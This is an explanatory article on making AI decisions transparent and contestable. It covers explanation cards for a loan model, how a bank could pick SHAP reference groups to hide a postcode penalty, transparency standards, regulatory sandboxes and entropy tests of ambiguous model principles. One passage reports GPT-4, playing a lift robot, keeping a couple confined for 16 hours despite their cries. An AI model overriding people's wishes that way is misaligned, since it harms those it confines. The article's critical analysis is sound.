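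The proposal builds on a mathematical result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Suppose the applicant knows only that the model is a continuous function. From a counterfactual, she learns one set of values that would get the loan, but a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, so the model could still give almost any combination of results to a sample of other applicants. Knowing that everyone within certain ranges gets the loan rules out some of those combinations. SHAP values are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size, but become informative if the trees are small enough.

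SHAP needs a different card. In a heart disease example, SHAP values for similar patients rose with age, which suggested that an older patient would get a higher risk score. But when the researchers changed only one patient's age, the model's prediction fell. The chart for age left out how age changed the effects of other features. The researchers' card adds two lines that show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as age varies. If the lines are far apart, a doctor shouldn't use the chart to judge the effect of age. The loan model doesn't have this problem because each feature contributes separately to the score.

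The applicant can't test the model to find out where the advice stops working, so the card requires the provider of the explanation to run these tests, state the limits and admit when an explanation supports no useful conclusion. In the loan case, the software firm could automate most of this with a text template, and the bank could add a statement of the applicant's rights. Cards are only a proposal, but Günther and colleagues suggest they could help firms comply with Articles 13 and 86.

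### A card for this applicant

The bank's original advice leaves no margin. With €6,400 in her account, the applicant would score exactly 0.70, and she would be refused again if her income fell by €100. The advice is monotone but fails both stability tests, so a useful card has to recommend more than the smallest possible change. An extra €4,000 would give her a score of 0.78 at her present address, or 0.70 just after a move within a flagged area.

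> An automated system refused your loan application. It used your income, account balance, time at your address and postcode. You scored 0.58 and needed 0.70. Your postcode took 0.30 off your score because many borrowers in your area are behind with their payments. Without this deduction, you would have qualified. We suggest increasing your balance by €4,000, to €8,000, to qualify. Saving more than this will not lower your score. If you stay at your address, this advice works as long as your income is at least €26,000. If you move within your postcode or to another flagged one, you need an income of at least €30,000. If you move to a postcode without a flag, your present income and balance are enough. We also refuse applicants in flagged postcodes who earn €29,000 to €32,000, have €3,500 to €4,500 in their account and have lived at their address for 6 to 12 months. The same increase would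 be enough for them. This advice applies to our current scoring rules, which may change before you reapply. If any of your details are wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of our staff to explain and review it.

The paragraph about the postcode and the offer of a review go beyond the published example for loans. They also answer the applicant's two questions, so she would probably change her verdict to a pass. A judge would have most of the required account, but would still need to check that it was true and decide whether the bank may use postcodes in this way.

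The card is long and contains more than a dozen figures, so some applicants may give up before they reach the offer of a review. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested their cards on users. Some American judges mistook counterfactuals for real changes in a defendant's record, and applicants might misread the cards in a similar way, which is a good reason to test them before banks start sending them out. If the card is shortened, the first thing to cut is probably the paragraph about other applicants, which is more useful to someone checking the model than to someone who wants a loan.

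### When the provider chooses the explanation

A card can make an explanation more reliable, but the provider still decides which explanation to give. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model all want the most helpful explanation, but a bank that has refused a customer a loan may prefer one that gives her nothing to dispute.

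The bank could do this without saying anything false. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group, which so far has been all applicants. Suppose the bank compares her only with applicants in flagged postcodes, whose average income, balance and time at their address are the same as everyone else's. The average flag in this group is 1, so the SHAP value for her postcode is −0.30 × (1 − 1) = 0. The other three values stay the same, and her time at her address becomes the largest factor. The values still add up to the difference between the group's average score, now 0.90, and her score of 0.58. If she asked whether her address was to blame, the bank could show her a table that gives her postcode a value of 0.

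Bordt and colleagues found a similar effect with artificial data, where changing the reference group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. A provider can also choose between versions of SHAP. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes one that shares credit between features that tend to vary together. In one of the paper's examples, a feature the model didn't use received as much credit as a related one it did use. If people in flagged postcodes tended to have lower incomes, this version could shift some of the attribution from the postcode to her income.

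More complicated models give the provider even more explanations to choose from. Using a credit dataset with 20 features and a common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In another test, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but even when they agreed about a person, their SHAP values could be quite different. An inspector can't settle such a conflict by looking for the true explanation, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output.

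An accurate card wouldn't prevent this kind of selection. The bank could describe exactly when its savings advice holds and still leave out the postcode, since the published loan card doesn't require the provider to name the most important factor. The bank also has a motive to leave it out, because a customer who reads that she could get the loan today by moving to a different area may well complain to a newspaper.

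Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can submit cases to the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. An examiner could enter this applicant's details twice and get 0.58 with the flag and 0.88 without it. This would show the flag's effect regardless of which reference group the bank prefers. Their conclusion is convincing for an inspector or a court expert, but the applicant usually has no such access and still needs someone to tell her what happened.

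### Grounds for changing the decision

Even an honest explanation may not be enough to overturn a refusal. Suppose the applicant learns that a neighbour across the road, with the same income, savings and time at the address, got a loan because the postcode boundary runs down the middle of the street. She may feel that they should get the same answer. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* shows that, even if she is right, the conflict proves only that the model got at least one of the two decisions wrong. The mistake may have been accepting the neighbour.

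The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that give a bank better reason, by its own standards, to change its decision. The simplest is evidence of an error in the data. If the applicant had lived at her address for 26 months but the bank had counted only from her latest lease, her correct score would be 0.76, and she should get the loan.

She could also point to relevant facts the model doesn't use, such as five years of on-time rent payments. Someone at the bank would have to judge how much these should count.

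The third kind of evidence is how other models would decide the applicant's case. Developers can often train several models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for particular people. If four out of ten such models would accept her, then by the paper's method the chance that her refusal was a mistake is at least 40%, assuming her data are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. The bank may not want to train nine more models, but without them she can't know how close the decision was.

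The paper also recommends letting people test a limited number of alternative values on the model to see whether a correction would change the result. The applicant could have used such a tool to check how moving would affect her result before she signed a new lease. But banks may resist, because these tests can reveal how the model works. With a formula as simple as this one, anyone who could choose the values and see the scores could work out every weight with only five tests.

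## Agreeing on requirements before and during development

The bank's letter in the loan example left out the postcode and the right to a review, and a more advanced explanation method wouldn't have added them. Someone would have needed to decide beforehand that the applicant would read the letter and had to be able to act on it. The table lists five ways of settling such questions, in the order a team would normally use them. The last column shows which kind of divergence each can help with: misunderstanding, reasonable disagreement or deliberate narrowing.

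| Method | What the team starts with | What it ends up with | Main cost | Helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the audience and purpose | A list of everyone the system affects | A question the system must answer for each group | Meetings | Misunderstanding |
| Set a level for each audience | The list and a risk assessment | A required level for each group, with reasons | The assessment, and building the features | Disagreement about how much is enough |
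| Use a common vocabulary | Draft contracts and documents | The same terms and headings on both sides | The standard, and rewriting documents | Misunderstanding |
| Work out the meaning on a real system | A prototype and a willing authority | An agreed interpretation and a report | Staff time at the company and the authority | Disagreement, and some narrowing |
| Involve affected people in the design | Draft explanations and people to try them | Explanations changed in response | Recruitment and skilled facilitators | Disagreement about whom to serve |

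Support for these methods comes mainly from argument and worked examples. Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing projects that used one of them with similar projects that didn't, although one study of participatory design reports better explanations.

### Naming the audience and purpose

In *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) propose a procedure for developers who must comply with transparency rules. They call it a step towards a "playbook" and begin with the words each profession uses.

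| Group | Common terms |
|---|---|
| Policymakers | Transparency, accountability, understandable, legibility, traceability, redress |
| Technologists | Explainability, transparency, interpretability, intelligibility, understandability, comprehensibility, recourse |

"Transparency" is the only term that policymakers and technologists share. According to Bell and colleagues, policymakers prefer terms about human thought and behaviour, while technologists use several words for understanding a system, none of which has an agreed definition.

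The lists help a team notice that it has a translation problem, but they don't solve it. Bell and colleagues treat "redress" and "recourse" as two names for the same thing, while other researchers distinguish recourse from contesting a decision. A lawmaker who writes "redress" may mean an appeal, and a developer who reads it as "recourse" may build a tool that advises people to save more money.

The procedure has four steps. The developer first lists the stakeholders, such as auditors, staff who use the system and people it affects. For each of them, the developer then chooses one or more of six goals: validity, trust, fairness, privacy, learning and support, and recourse. The third step is to define the purpose, a specific question that the explanation must answer, such as "Why was this loan refused?" Finally, the developer decides whether to explain the data, the algorithm or the outcome,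 and whether to explain one case or the whole system, and then picks a technical method. Researchers often work in the opposite direction, inventing a method first and then looking for people who need it.

Bell and colleagues illustrate the steps with software from Portugal's national employment agency. It rates unemployed people as having a low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for at least 12 months, and job counsellors use the rating when they offer retraining or other help. The counsellors received SHAP values for the main factors behind each rating, and the agency's policy officials received an audit of the whole algorithm for bias. But the developers had not considered the job-seekers. Someone with a low-risk rating might want to appeal, because the rating could keep them from getting better support. Their goal would be recourse, and they might ask, "Why do you think I'll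 find work soon, and who can change that?", which SHAP values can answer only in part.

Researchers found that the explanations given to the counsellors increased confidence in the decisions but made the decisions slightly worse, even though the developers had identified the counsellors as an audience and chosen a popular method for them. The procedure wouldn't have caught this, because it ends with the choice of a method and has no step for testing the explanation on its audience.

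Bell and colleagues applied their steps to the Portuguese system after others had built it, so the example can't show that a team following them would have remembered the job-seekers. They assign most of the work to developers, who know the available tools and can add them most easily. That is a good reason to let developers choose the method, but counsellors and job-seekers probably know more about which questions matter. The procedure also has no rule for resolving conflicts between groups, although Bell and colleagues suggest that affected people's needs may deserve more weight than those of managers or auditors. It does produce a written list, so an inspector can see if a company has left affected people off it.

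### Setting a level for each audience

Once a team knows its audiences, it has to decide how much transparency to give each of them. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has a standard for this, IEEE 7001-2021. IEEE (2022) lists it as active and offers it free through a programme for selected standards.

In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard they helped to write. It covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For each level, the draft defines a property that an assessor can find present or absent. A well-designed system would usually meet level 1 already, while some higher levels required techniques that researchers were still developing.

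A company can use the scales to assess a finished product or to specify a new one. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional company that makes household vacuum robots and wants to sell one to hospitals. Its designers visit healthcare facilities, talk to staff and cleaning contractors, and choose a level for each stakeholder group. The table summarizes the draft's levels for users and accident investigators, with the company's choices in bold.

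| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances** | **A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident** |
| 2 | **An interactive visual guide** | **A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements** |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | **A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions** |
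| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Suppose the robot knocks over a patient's walking frame. The cleaner can look up how the robot should have behaved near an obstacle. An investigator can replay the log and find that the robot detected the frame and decided to turn left, but the log doesn't record why. The company considers this acceptable because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The company has to write such justifications down, which may be the most useful part of the exercise, because a hospital with many frail patients could read them before anyone builds the robot and ask for level 4.

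Level 3 for investigators requires the log to follow an existing standard, but Winfield and colleagues note that no such standard existed for robots in general. The company in the example would have to find one that fits, help write one or accept a lower level.

A robot can appear to meet some levels without actually meeting them. A language model can now fluently answer "Why did you just do that?", whether or not the answer matches the cause of the robot's behaviour. The draft counts only honest information about actual causes as transparency. An assessor can quickly confirm that the robot answers the question, but would need the logs and perhaps the source code to confirm that the answers are true.

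The minimum for compliance is very low, since level 1 for a single group is enough. A manufacturer that provides only a manual could therefore claim to comply with an international transparency standard. Winfield and colleagues warn that claiming compliance without giving details would be misleading, and want companies to state their level for every group. A company that wants to narrow the principle has a reason to leave those levels out of its advertising.

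The scales also suit robots better than decisions about people. The draft covers loan software, but a refused applicant doesn't clearly belong to any of the five groups. The user is the bank's clerk, who could ask "Why did you just do that?" and get an answer. As a member of the public, the applicant could expect to learn that she is dealing with an autonomous system and what data it collects. A bank would have to add a sixth group for people like her. Lawyers may draw on the evidence prepared for investigators, but the levels specific to them in the vacuum robot example concern the company's quality certificates, risk assessment, governance and audit trails. These help a court judge how careful the company was, but are little help in explaining why one person got a particular result.

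There is little public evidence of how the standard has been used. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, a study of how people react to robots, used it to design an experiment in which a robot gave people more information, supported by gestures and signs. The experiment didn't compare products designed with and without the standard. Winfield and colleagues hoped that more precise versions would follow for areas such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles, but IEEE lists no active projects for the group that wrote the original.

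### Using a common vocabulary

A team and its customer can agree on audiences and levels and still use the same words differently in their contract. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 12792 in November 2025 to give people from different backgrounds the same terminology for transparency. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) adopts it unchanged as a European standard.

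The standard is a taxonomy, meaning a classified list, of things an organisation may need to disclose. It has four parts:

- **Context** covers matters outside the software, such as labour practices, consumers' needs and the environment.
- **System** covers the purpose of the whole product, its limits, its logs, and its recommended and precluded uses.
- **Model** covers the type of technology, how the developer built it and which features it takes from the input.
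- **Dataset** covers where the data came from, how people prepared them, and their biases and limitations.

To use it, an organisation works out who needs information and why, drops the items on the list that don't apply, and documents the rest under the standard headings. This could have helped the benefits office whose lawyer wrote "the model must be interpretable" and meant a simple scorecard. If the contract had required an entry for "type of technology used", the developer would have had to write "deep neural network", and the lawyer could have objected before signing.

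Different companies can also write different parts. A firm that builds recruitment software on another company's general-purpose model can refer to that company's documentation for the model, but writes its own account of how customers should use the finished product. This saves work and makes it clearer who has to explain what.

A shared list of headings can't settle how much to write under each one. The standard defines transparency as making "appropriate information" available to "relevant stakeholders", but groups disagree about which information is appropriate and which stakeholders are relevant. It also allows an organisation to weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure, and gives examples of information that may have to stay private, such as proprietary source code or the pay of the people who labelled the data. These exceptions are sensible, but a company that wants to disclose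 very little could use them as excuses. The shared vocabulary therefore helps prevent misunderstanding but does little to stop organisations from narrowing what transparency requires.

ISO (2025) charges 181 Swiss francs for the standard. That is a negligible expense for a software firm, but perhaps not for an advice centre that wants to check the firm's documents against the standard.

A European standard is "harmonised" if the European Commission requested it to support a particular law and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The first one for high-risk AI systems is EN 18286:2026, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management,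 meaning a company's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The transparency taxonomy was not a harmonised standard at that time. A provider can use it to organise the documents for Article 13, but doing so doesn't lead authorities to presume that they are sufficient.

Without a harmonised standard for transparency, teams have to write their own lists of checks or borrow existing ones. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* divides transparency into explainability, traceability of models and data, disclosure of AI use, and interpretability for end-users, and lists eight checks across them. Six test whether procedures, documents or notices exist, and the other two test whether the system can produce explanations, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced its output. None of the eight requires asking the people who read these notices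 or explanations what they understood.

The paper tries out its checks on software that detects cyberattacks in vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. The explanations help engineers see why the software flagged an intrusion. Engineers are a reasonable audience for a security tool, but the trial doesn't show how well the checks would work if the explanations were for a benefits claimant.

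### Working out the meaning on a real system

Some disagreements appear only when people have a working system in front of them. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a new product under an authority's supervision and receives guidance on the law. The AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, explain how a sandbox could give vague legal terms a usable meaning. One of the two ideas they take from sociology is the boundary object, which is something that several professions share but approach differently. For example, an engineer sees an AI system as something to build, a lawyer sees it as something to assess and an executive sees it as something to manage. These professions can work together as long as the object has enough common structure.

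When that structure is missing, people have to create it. The researcher Charlotte Lee called the documents, tables, prototypes and other objects they use for this "boundary negotiating artifacts". A draft letter to rejected job applicants could become one if an engineer and a lawyer both marked it up. The engineer might cross out a reason the model can't reliably provide, and the lawyer might cross out a sentence that no applicant could dispute. Their corrections would show a disagreement that neither had noticed when they both asked for "a clear explanation".

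Suppose a small firm brings its recruitment software to a sandbox. The AI Act requires the system to be transparent enough for employers to interpret its output, and the firm proposes to meet this by listing three reasons for each candidate's rank. The authority's staff try it and object that employers can't tell a narrow difference between candidates from a wide one. The firm adds the scores, tests the screen again and brings back the results. The firm and the authority repeat this until they agree on what the requirement means for this product, then write an exit report together. Other authorities and companies can use the report, and if the same difficulty keeps coming up, the Commission may clarify its rules.

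Software can track these negotiations. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues discuss a proposed tool, the Sandbox Configurator, in which lawyers, engineers and other specialists record their requirements in a common machine-readable format. Each group sees the results on a dashboard suited to its role. The tool preserves earlier versions, so participants can see where they still differ and whether the changes between versions are getting smaller. Smaller changes may mean the groups are reaching agreement, but they could also mean the weaker side has stopped objecting.

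The paper develops a theory and doesn't test it in a sandbox. The nearest evidence it cites comes from "policy prototyping", in which people try to apply a draft or newly adopted rule before it takes full effect. A 2022 exercise with more than fifty companies found unclear or impractical requirements in the proposed AI Act, including some on transparency, and produced recommendations for improving them. In a 2025 workshop on human oversight, companies, civil society groups and technical experts went through four phases, from describing a system's uses to drafting compliance documents. They found the vague wording a problem, but also valued the room it gave them to consider different points of view. These exercises are decent evidence that people can find ambiguities together, but they don't show that the resulting systems were easier for anyone to understand or challenge.

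Sandboxes also have weaknesses. Companies may see little benefit in joining, and authorities in different countries may interpret the same article differently. An authority with few technical experts may have to take the company's word for what is possible. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the decisions of the regulator that supervises them. They also accept that dedicated workshops are hard to organise on a large scale.

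Job applicants are missing from this example. The main exchange is between the firm and the authority, although one proposal for public-sector sandboxes would also admit civil society groups. Without someone to speak for applicants, the firm and the authority could agree on an excellent screen for employers and never discuss the rejection letter.

### Involving affected people in the design

In participatory design, the people who will use or live with a system help design it. For the rejection letter, the firm could recruit people who have recently applied for jobs, give them a realistic refusal and a draft explanation, and ask what they would do next. If they can't say, the designers change the draft and try again. The firm should end up with a better letter and a list of the participants' requests, with its reasons for the ones it turned down. A bank could also ask loan applicants which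 lines to cut from a long explanation card.

Bell and colleagues cite one success, in communal energy accounting, where software helps work out what households owe for shared energy. Researchers used participatory design to explain the algorithm better to its users. But a household that questions its energy bill is in a different position from someone accused of benefits fraud, and claimants may not trust a benefits office enough to speak openly. The success is therefore a good reason to try the method elsewhere, but a weaker reason to expect the same result.

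The Vienna interviews suggest why participation might help. A design team that relied only on the AI practitioners' list of questions would probably have missed people's questions about an institution's motives.

*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) identifies four difficulties in bringing people together to agree on requirements: the number of people and places an AI product can affect, the skills needed to run the discussions, the participants' uneven knowledge of computing, and their different experiences of the problem. Facilitators may have to negotiate, resolve conflicts and protect participants' privacy, and a small firm is unlikely to have staff who can do this.

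Allison-Hope and colleagues also worry that regulation could turn participation into a formality. If everyone knows that officials will study the record for years, they may speak less freely, and companies may hold separate discussions for the regulator that have no influence on the product. As a remedy, they suggest that regulators accept anonymised summaries and evidence of what a company has learned over time. But summaries make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company ignored its participants. The paper's insights are informed opinion, selected from advice its contributors often found themselves repeating. Four of the five contributors worked at the time for Google, which would have to follow the rules.

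Some kinds of regulation do encourage companies to treat participation as a formality. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes, under fairness, a check on whether affected users and communities take part in design and testing. A company might pass this check by holding a single meeting that has no effect on the product. An inspector would learn more by asking which features changed because of the participants, and whether they could have persuaded the company not to launch. Allison-Hope and colleagues support leaving open the option not to launch, which they call "getting to no". Without it, claimants who think an office shouldn't score them at all can only help improve the wording of the letter.

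### Should the definition stay open?

All of these methods make a principle more specific, but there is a serious argument against doing so too soon. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that lawmakers should aim for legal certainty in the long term, but argue that they can't remove all doubt in advance. If lawmakers fix detailed measures and thresholds early, new technology may not fit them. Lawmakers or standards committees then have to add more rules, which can fragment the system further. Companies may also stop discussing what a requirement is for and treat it as a checklist item. Early definitions can favour those with the time and money to help write them, usually large companies.

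Suppose that in 2019 legislators had required a SHAP chart with every automated refusal. Banks would still have to send the charts, even though many data scientists misread them, and a bank that had found a better explanation would have to pay for both.

Allison-Hope and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experience in other fields. They would generally put broad aims and procedures in law, which is slow to change, and leave detailed technical requirements to voluntary industry standards. They point out that legislators drafted the AI Act before generative AI became prominent. However, a voluntary standard is weakest against a company that deliberately reads a principle narrowly, because the company can decline to follow it.

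The main reply is that other people bear the consequences while companies and regulators learn. A better definition in 2028 won't help a job applicant who is refused without explanation this month. Waiting for details can also delay the duties themselves. According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late, giving companies 16 more months to comply for the sensitive uses in Annex III.

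Article 50, by contrast, was enforced before its terms were fully settled. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the new transparency rules on 2 August, when the Commission's guidelines weren't yet formally in force. So lawmakers can make a duty enforceable before every term is settled. The comparison has limits, because an inspector can check a chatbot's notice far more easily than the reasons for a refusal.

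The two positions are compatible if the law fixes what a person must receive and leaves the technical method open. For example, the law could require an organisation that refuses someone to tell them that it used an automated system, which of their data counted against them, and who will correct a mistake and by when. The organisation could do this with SHAP, counterfactuals or a simple scorecard, and could change its method later. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case, where it ruled on what the customer must be able to understand but did not prescribe a format. People would still argue about what "counted against them" means, and a sandbox would be a good place to work that out.

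Deckenbrunnen and colleagues give this compromise some support. They say that the value of uncertainty does not justify leaving requirements vague on purpose, and they favour a common core with flexible details. The "bathtub" in their title is a sociological model in which learning begins when the law puts pressure on companies, whose experience then flows back to lawmakers. A firm with no enforceable duty has less reason to enter a sandbox, and a claimant with no right to an explanation has less to complain about, so regulators hear less about what goes wrong.

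A minimum can still do harm if companies treat it as the most they have to provide. The case for accepting that risk is strongest where someone can lose a job, a home or benefits because of a bad decision, and where lawmakers set a date to review the rule. It is much weaker for a film recommender, whose users lose little if regulators take a few more years to decide what counts as a good explanation.

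## Testing whether a written principle is read the same way

A team that has agreed on the wording of a requirement can check whether other people read it the same way before anyone relies on it. The team gives several readers the requirement and the same set of cases, and asks them whether each case complies. If the readers often disagree, the wording is ambiguous, even if the team thought it was clear.

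*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure for the written principles developers use to train AI models. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle picked at random from a list. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and developers use these judgments for further training. If the principle is ambiguous, the result depends on how the judging model happens to read it.

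To illustrate the problem, He and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot that controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift because of a deadly epidemic outside and was still keeping them there after 16 hours of shouting and crying, whereas a reader who counted imprisonment as harm would have opened the doors.

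Legal systems have ways of limiting this kind of discretion. American agencies write detailed rules to fill in vague statutes, courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague, and judges follow precedents and "canons", customary guidelines for interpreting legal texts. He and colleagues found little like this in the training of AI models. They borrowed two remedies: rewriting an ambiguous rule, as an agency might, and telling the interpreter which canon to follow.

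### Entropy as a measure of ambiguity

He and colleagues measure disagreement as entropy, a quantity from information theory that shows how evenly a set of answers is divided. If a share *p* of the interpreters answer yes and the rest answer no, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A unanimous answer has an entropy of 0. If ten interpreters split five to five, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. If only one of the ten dissents, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, nearly half the maximum. A rule's score is its average entropy over all the cases.

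The researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published in 2023. The cases were real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. Five open-weight models judged whether ChatGPT's response complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases.

The models disagreed most about the rule that required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They failed to agree in 94% of cases, and the average entropy was 0.81. Many ordinary conversations have nothing to do with equality, so it is hard to say whether a response such as a soup recipe complies.

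### Rewriting the rule

For the first remedy, He and colleagues used a single model as the judge but gave it 12 instructions for reading a rule, to stand in for 12 interpreters. One was to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, another was to follow the rule's purpose, and another was to treat anything the rule didn't mention as outside its scope. The researchers picked the five rules on which the readings differed most and collected cases with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning that at least four of the 12 readings disagreed with the rest.

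A smaller model then rewrote the rules by one of two methods. In the first, it was given three difficult cases and wrote ten new versions. The researchers kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In the second, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, basing 80% of the reward on agreement among the readings and 20% on closeness to the original text.

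The table shows the best rewrites, all from the second method, with their scores on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used for the rewriting.

| What the original required of a response | What the rewrite required | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
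| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a ban. This makes the rule easier to apply, because a soup recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but whether it opposes torture is debatable. The new rule also requires less, since a response that described torture with indifference could satisfy the rewrite and fail the original. He and colleagues acknowledge a difference in meaning, though their discussion mixes up the two versions.

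Seven people compared the rewrites with the originals, and most of them found no substantial change in the five shown above. The first method failed this check on four of the five rules. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original "song or rhyme" that promotes safety. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but including one has almost nothing to do with the rule's aim.

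### Telling the interpreter how to read it

The second remedy keeps the rule unchanged and gives every interpreter the same instruction for reading it. He and colleagues tested this on the five original models, using the five rules that had produced the most disagreement. The best instruction lowered the entropy of the equality rule from 0.81 to 0.55, and that of a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user from 0.59 to 0.40.

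No instruction worked best for every rule. Telling interpreters to treat anything unmentioned as outside the rule's scope helped with the rule about assumptions (0.59 to 0.41), but not with one about preferring human control (0.64 to 0.67). Rewriting the rules produced larger reductions, but the two experiments used different rules and interpreters, so they don't show which remedy is better.

Leaving out the instruction also favours broad readings, because all five models tended towards them by default. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 give human readers similar help, and a test with inspectors could show whether the guidelines make their decisions more consistent.

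The same list of principles can produce different decisions, depending on how someone combines them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using such a list to choose the better of two chatbot answers. In one, a model read the whole list and decided. In the other, each principle that applied counted as one vote. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time, or 78% after the researchers improved the principles. They conclude that a set of principles should be evaluated together with whoever or whatever applies it.

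Longer documents alone don't solve the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec describes in detail how its models should behave, but when Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it, each pair of models agreed on roughly 68–77% of the responses.

In one case, a user asked for a "fully transparent" account of a bank's loan algorithm. The chatbot explained that it had no access to such an algorithm and gave a simplified example instead. One judge accepted this, while another found a violation because the response lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues use such disagreements to find passages that need a clearer definition or another example.

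### Two versions of a transparency rule

In an invented example, a bank applies the same test to transparency by asking ten interpreters to consider four ways of handling a refused loan application. The interpreters are three developers, two inspectors, two judges and three rejected loan applicants. They first judge each case under the rule "The system must be transparent."

They then use a longer version, which names the audience, object, purpose and proof:

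> The bank must tell every refused applicant by letter which item of their data counted most against them and who can correct a mistake, so that they can dispute the refusal. At least nine in ten test readers must be able to name both after reading the letter.

| Case | Short rule: yes–no | Entropy | Longer rule: yes–no | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter gives only a savings target, but the bank holds full documentation | 5–5 | 1.00 | 0–10 | 0 |
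| The bank publishes its formula, but the letter gives no reason | 6–4 | 0.97 | 1–9 | 0.47 |
| The letter names the applicant's postcode and a contact, but the formula is secret | 7–3 | 0.88 | 10–0 | 0 |
| The letter names "your financial history" and a contact | 5–5 | 1.00 | 6–4 | 0.97 |
| **Average** | | **0.96** | | **0.36** |

In the last two cases, enough test readers could repeat the reason and the contact. The longer rule resolves most of the interpreters' disagreements, but they still disagree about whether "your financial history" is an item of data. The bank could add a requirement that the letter identify the particular entry, such as a missed payment in March, and run the test again.

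### Agreement on the wrong rule

Low entropy means that interpreters agree, but they may agree on a bad rule. Suppose the bank replaces the longer version with "The letter must state that an automated system assessed the application." All ten interpreters could apply this the same way, so its entropy would be 0. It would score best of the three rules, but only because it leaves out the reason that applicants asked for. A company that wanted to narrow the principle could present the score as proof that it had made the rule clearer.

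He and colleagues admit that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule matches its author's intention. The reward for staying close to the original text helps only a little, since a small edit can remove an important duty. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the journal issue that carried He and colleagues' paper, lists refining rules "without resorting to merely consistency" among the field's open questions.

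As a partial safeguard, each group could choose a few cases before the rewriting starts and say what the verdict on each should be. The applicants might choose the letter with only a savings target, which they want the rule to forbid. The team would then reject any rewrite that allowed that letter, or at least have to explain why it accepted one. This wouldn't settle disagreements between groups about the right verdict, but it would prevent the team from dropping a group's concern without noticing.

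The score also depends on who is on the panel. In the first case under the short rule, the developers and inspectors might all say yes and the judges and applicants all say no. The same 5–5 result could come from disagreement within every group, and that would call for a different response. A panel of nine developers and one applicant could score 0.47 even if the two groups disagreed completely, and the applicant would look like an outlier. A team should therefore publish the votes by group as well as the average.

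Another doubt is that the interpreters are simulated. One model given 12 different instructions may produce 12 readings, but none of them comes from someone who has lost a benefit or had to defend a judgment on appeal. In addition, He and colleagues chose the 12 instructions themselves, and found that about four accounted for most of the disagreement.

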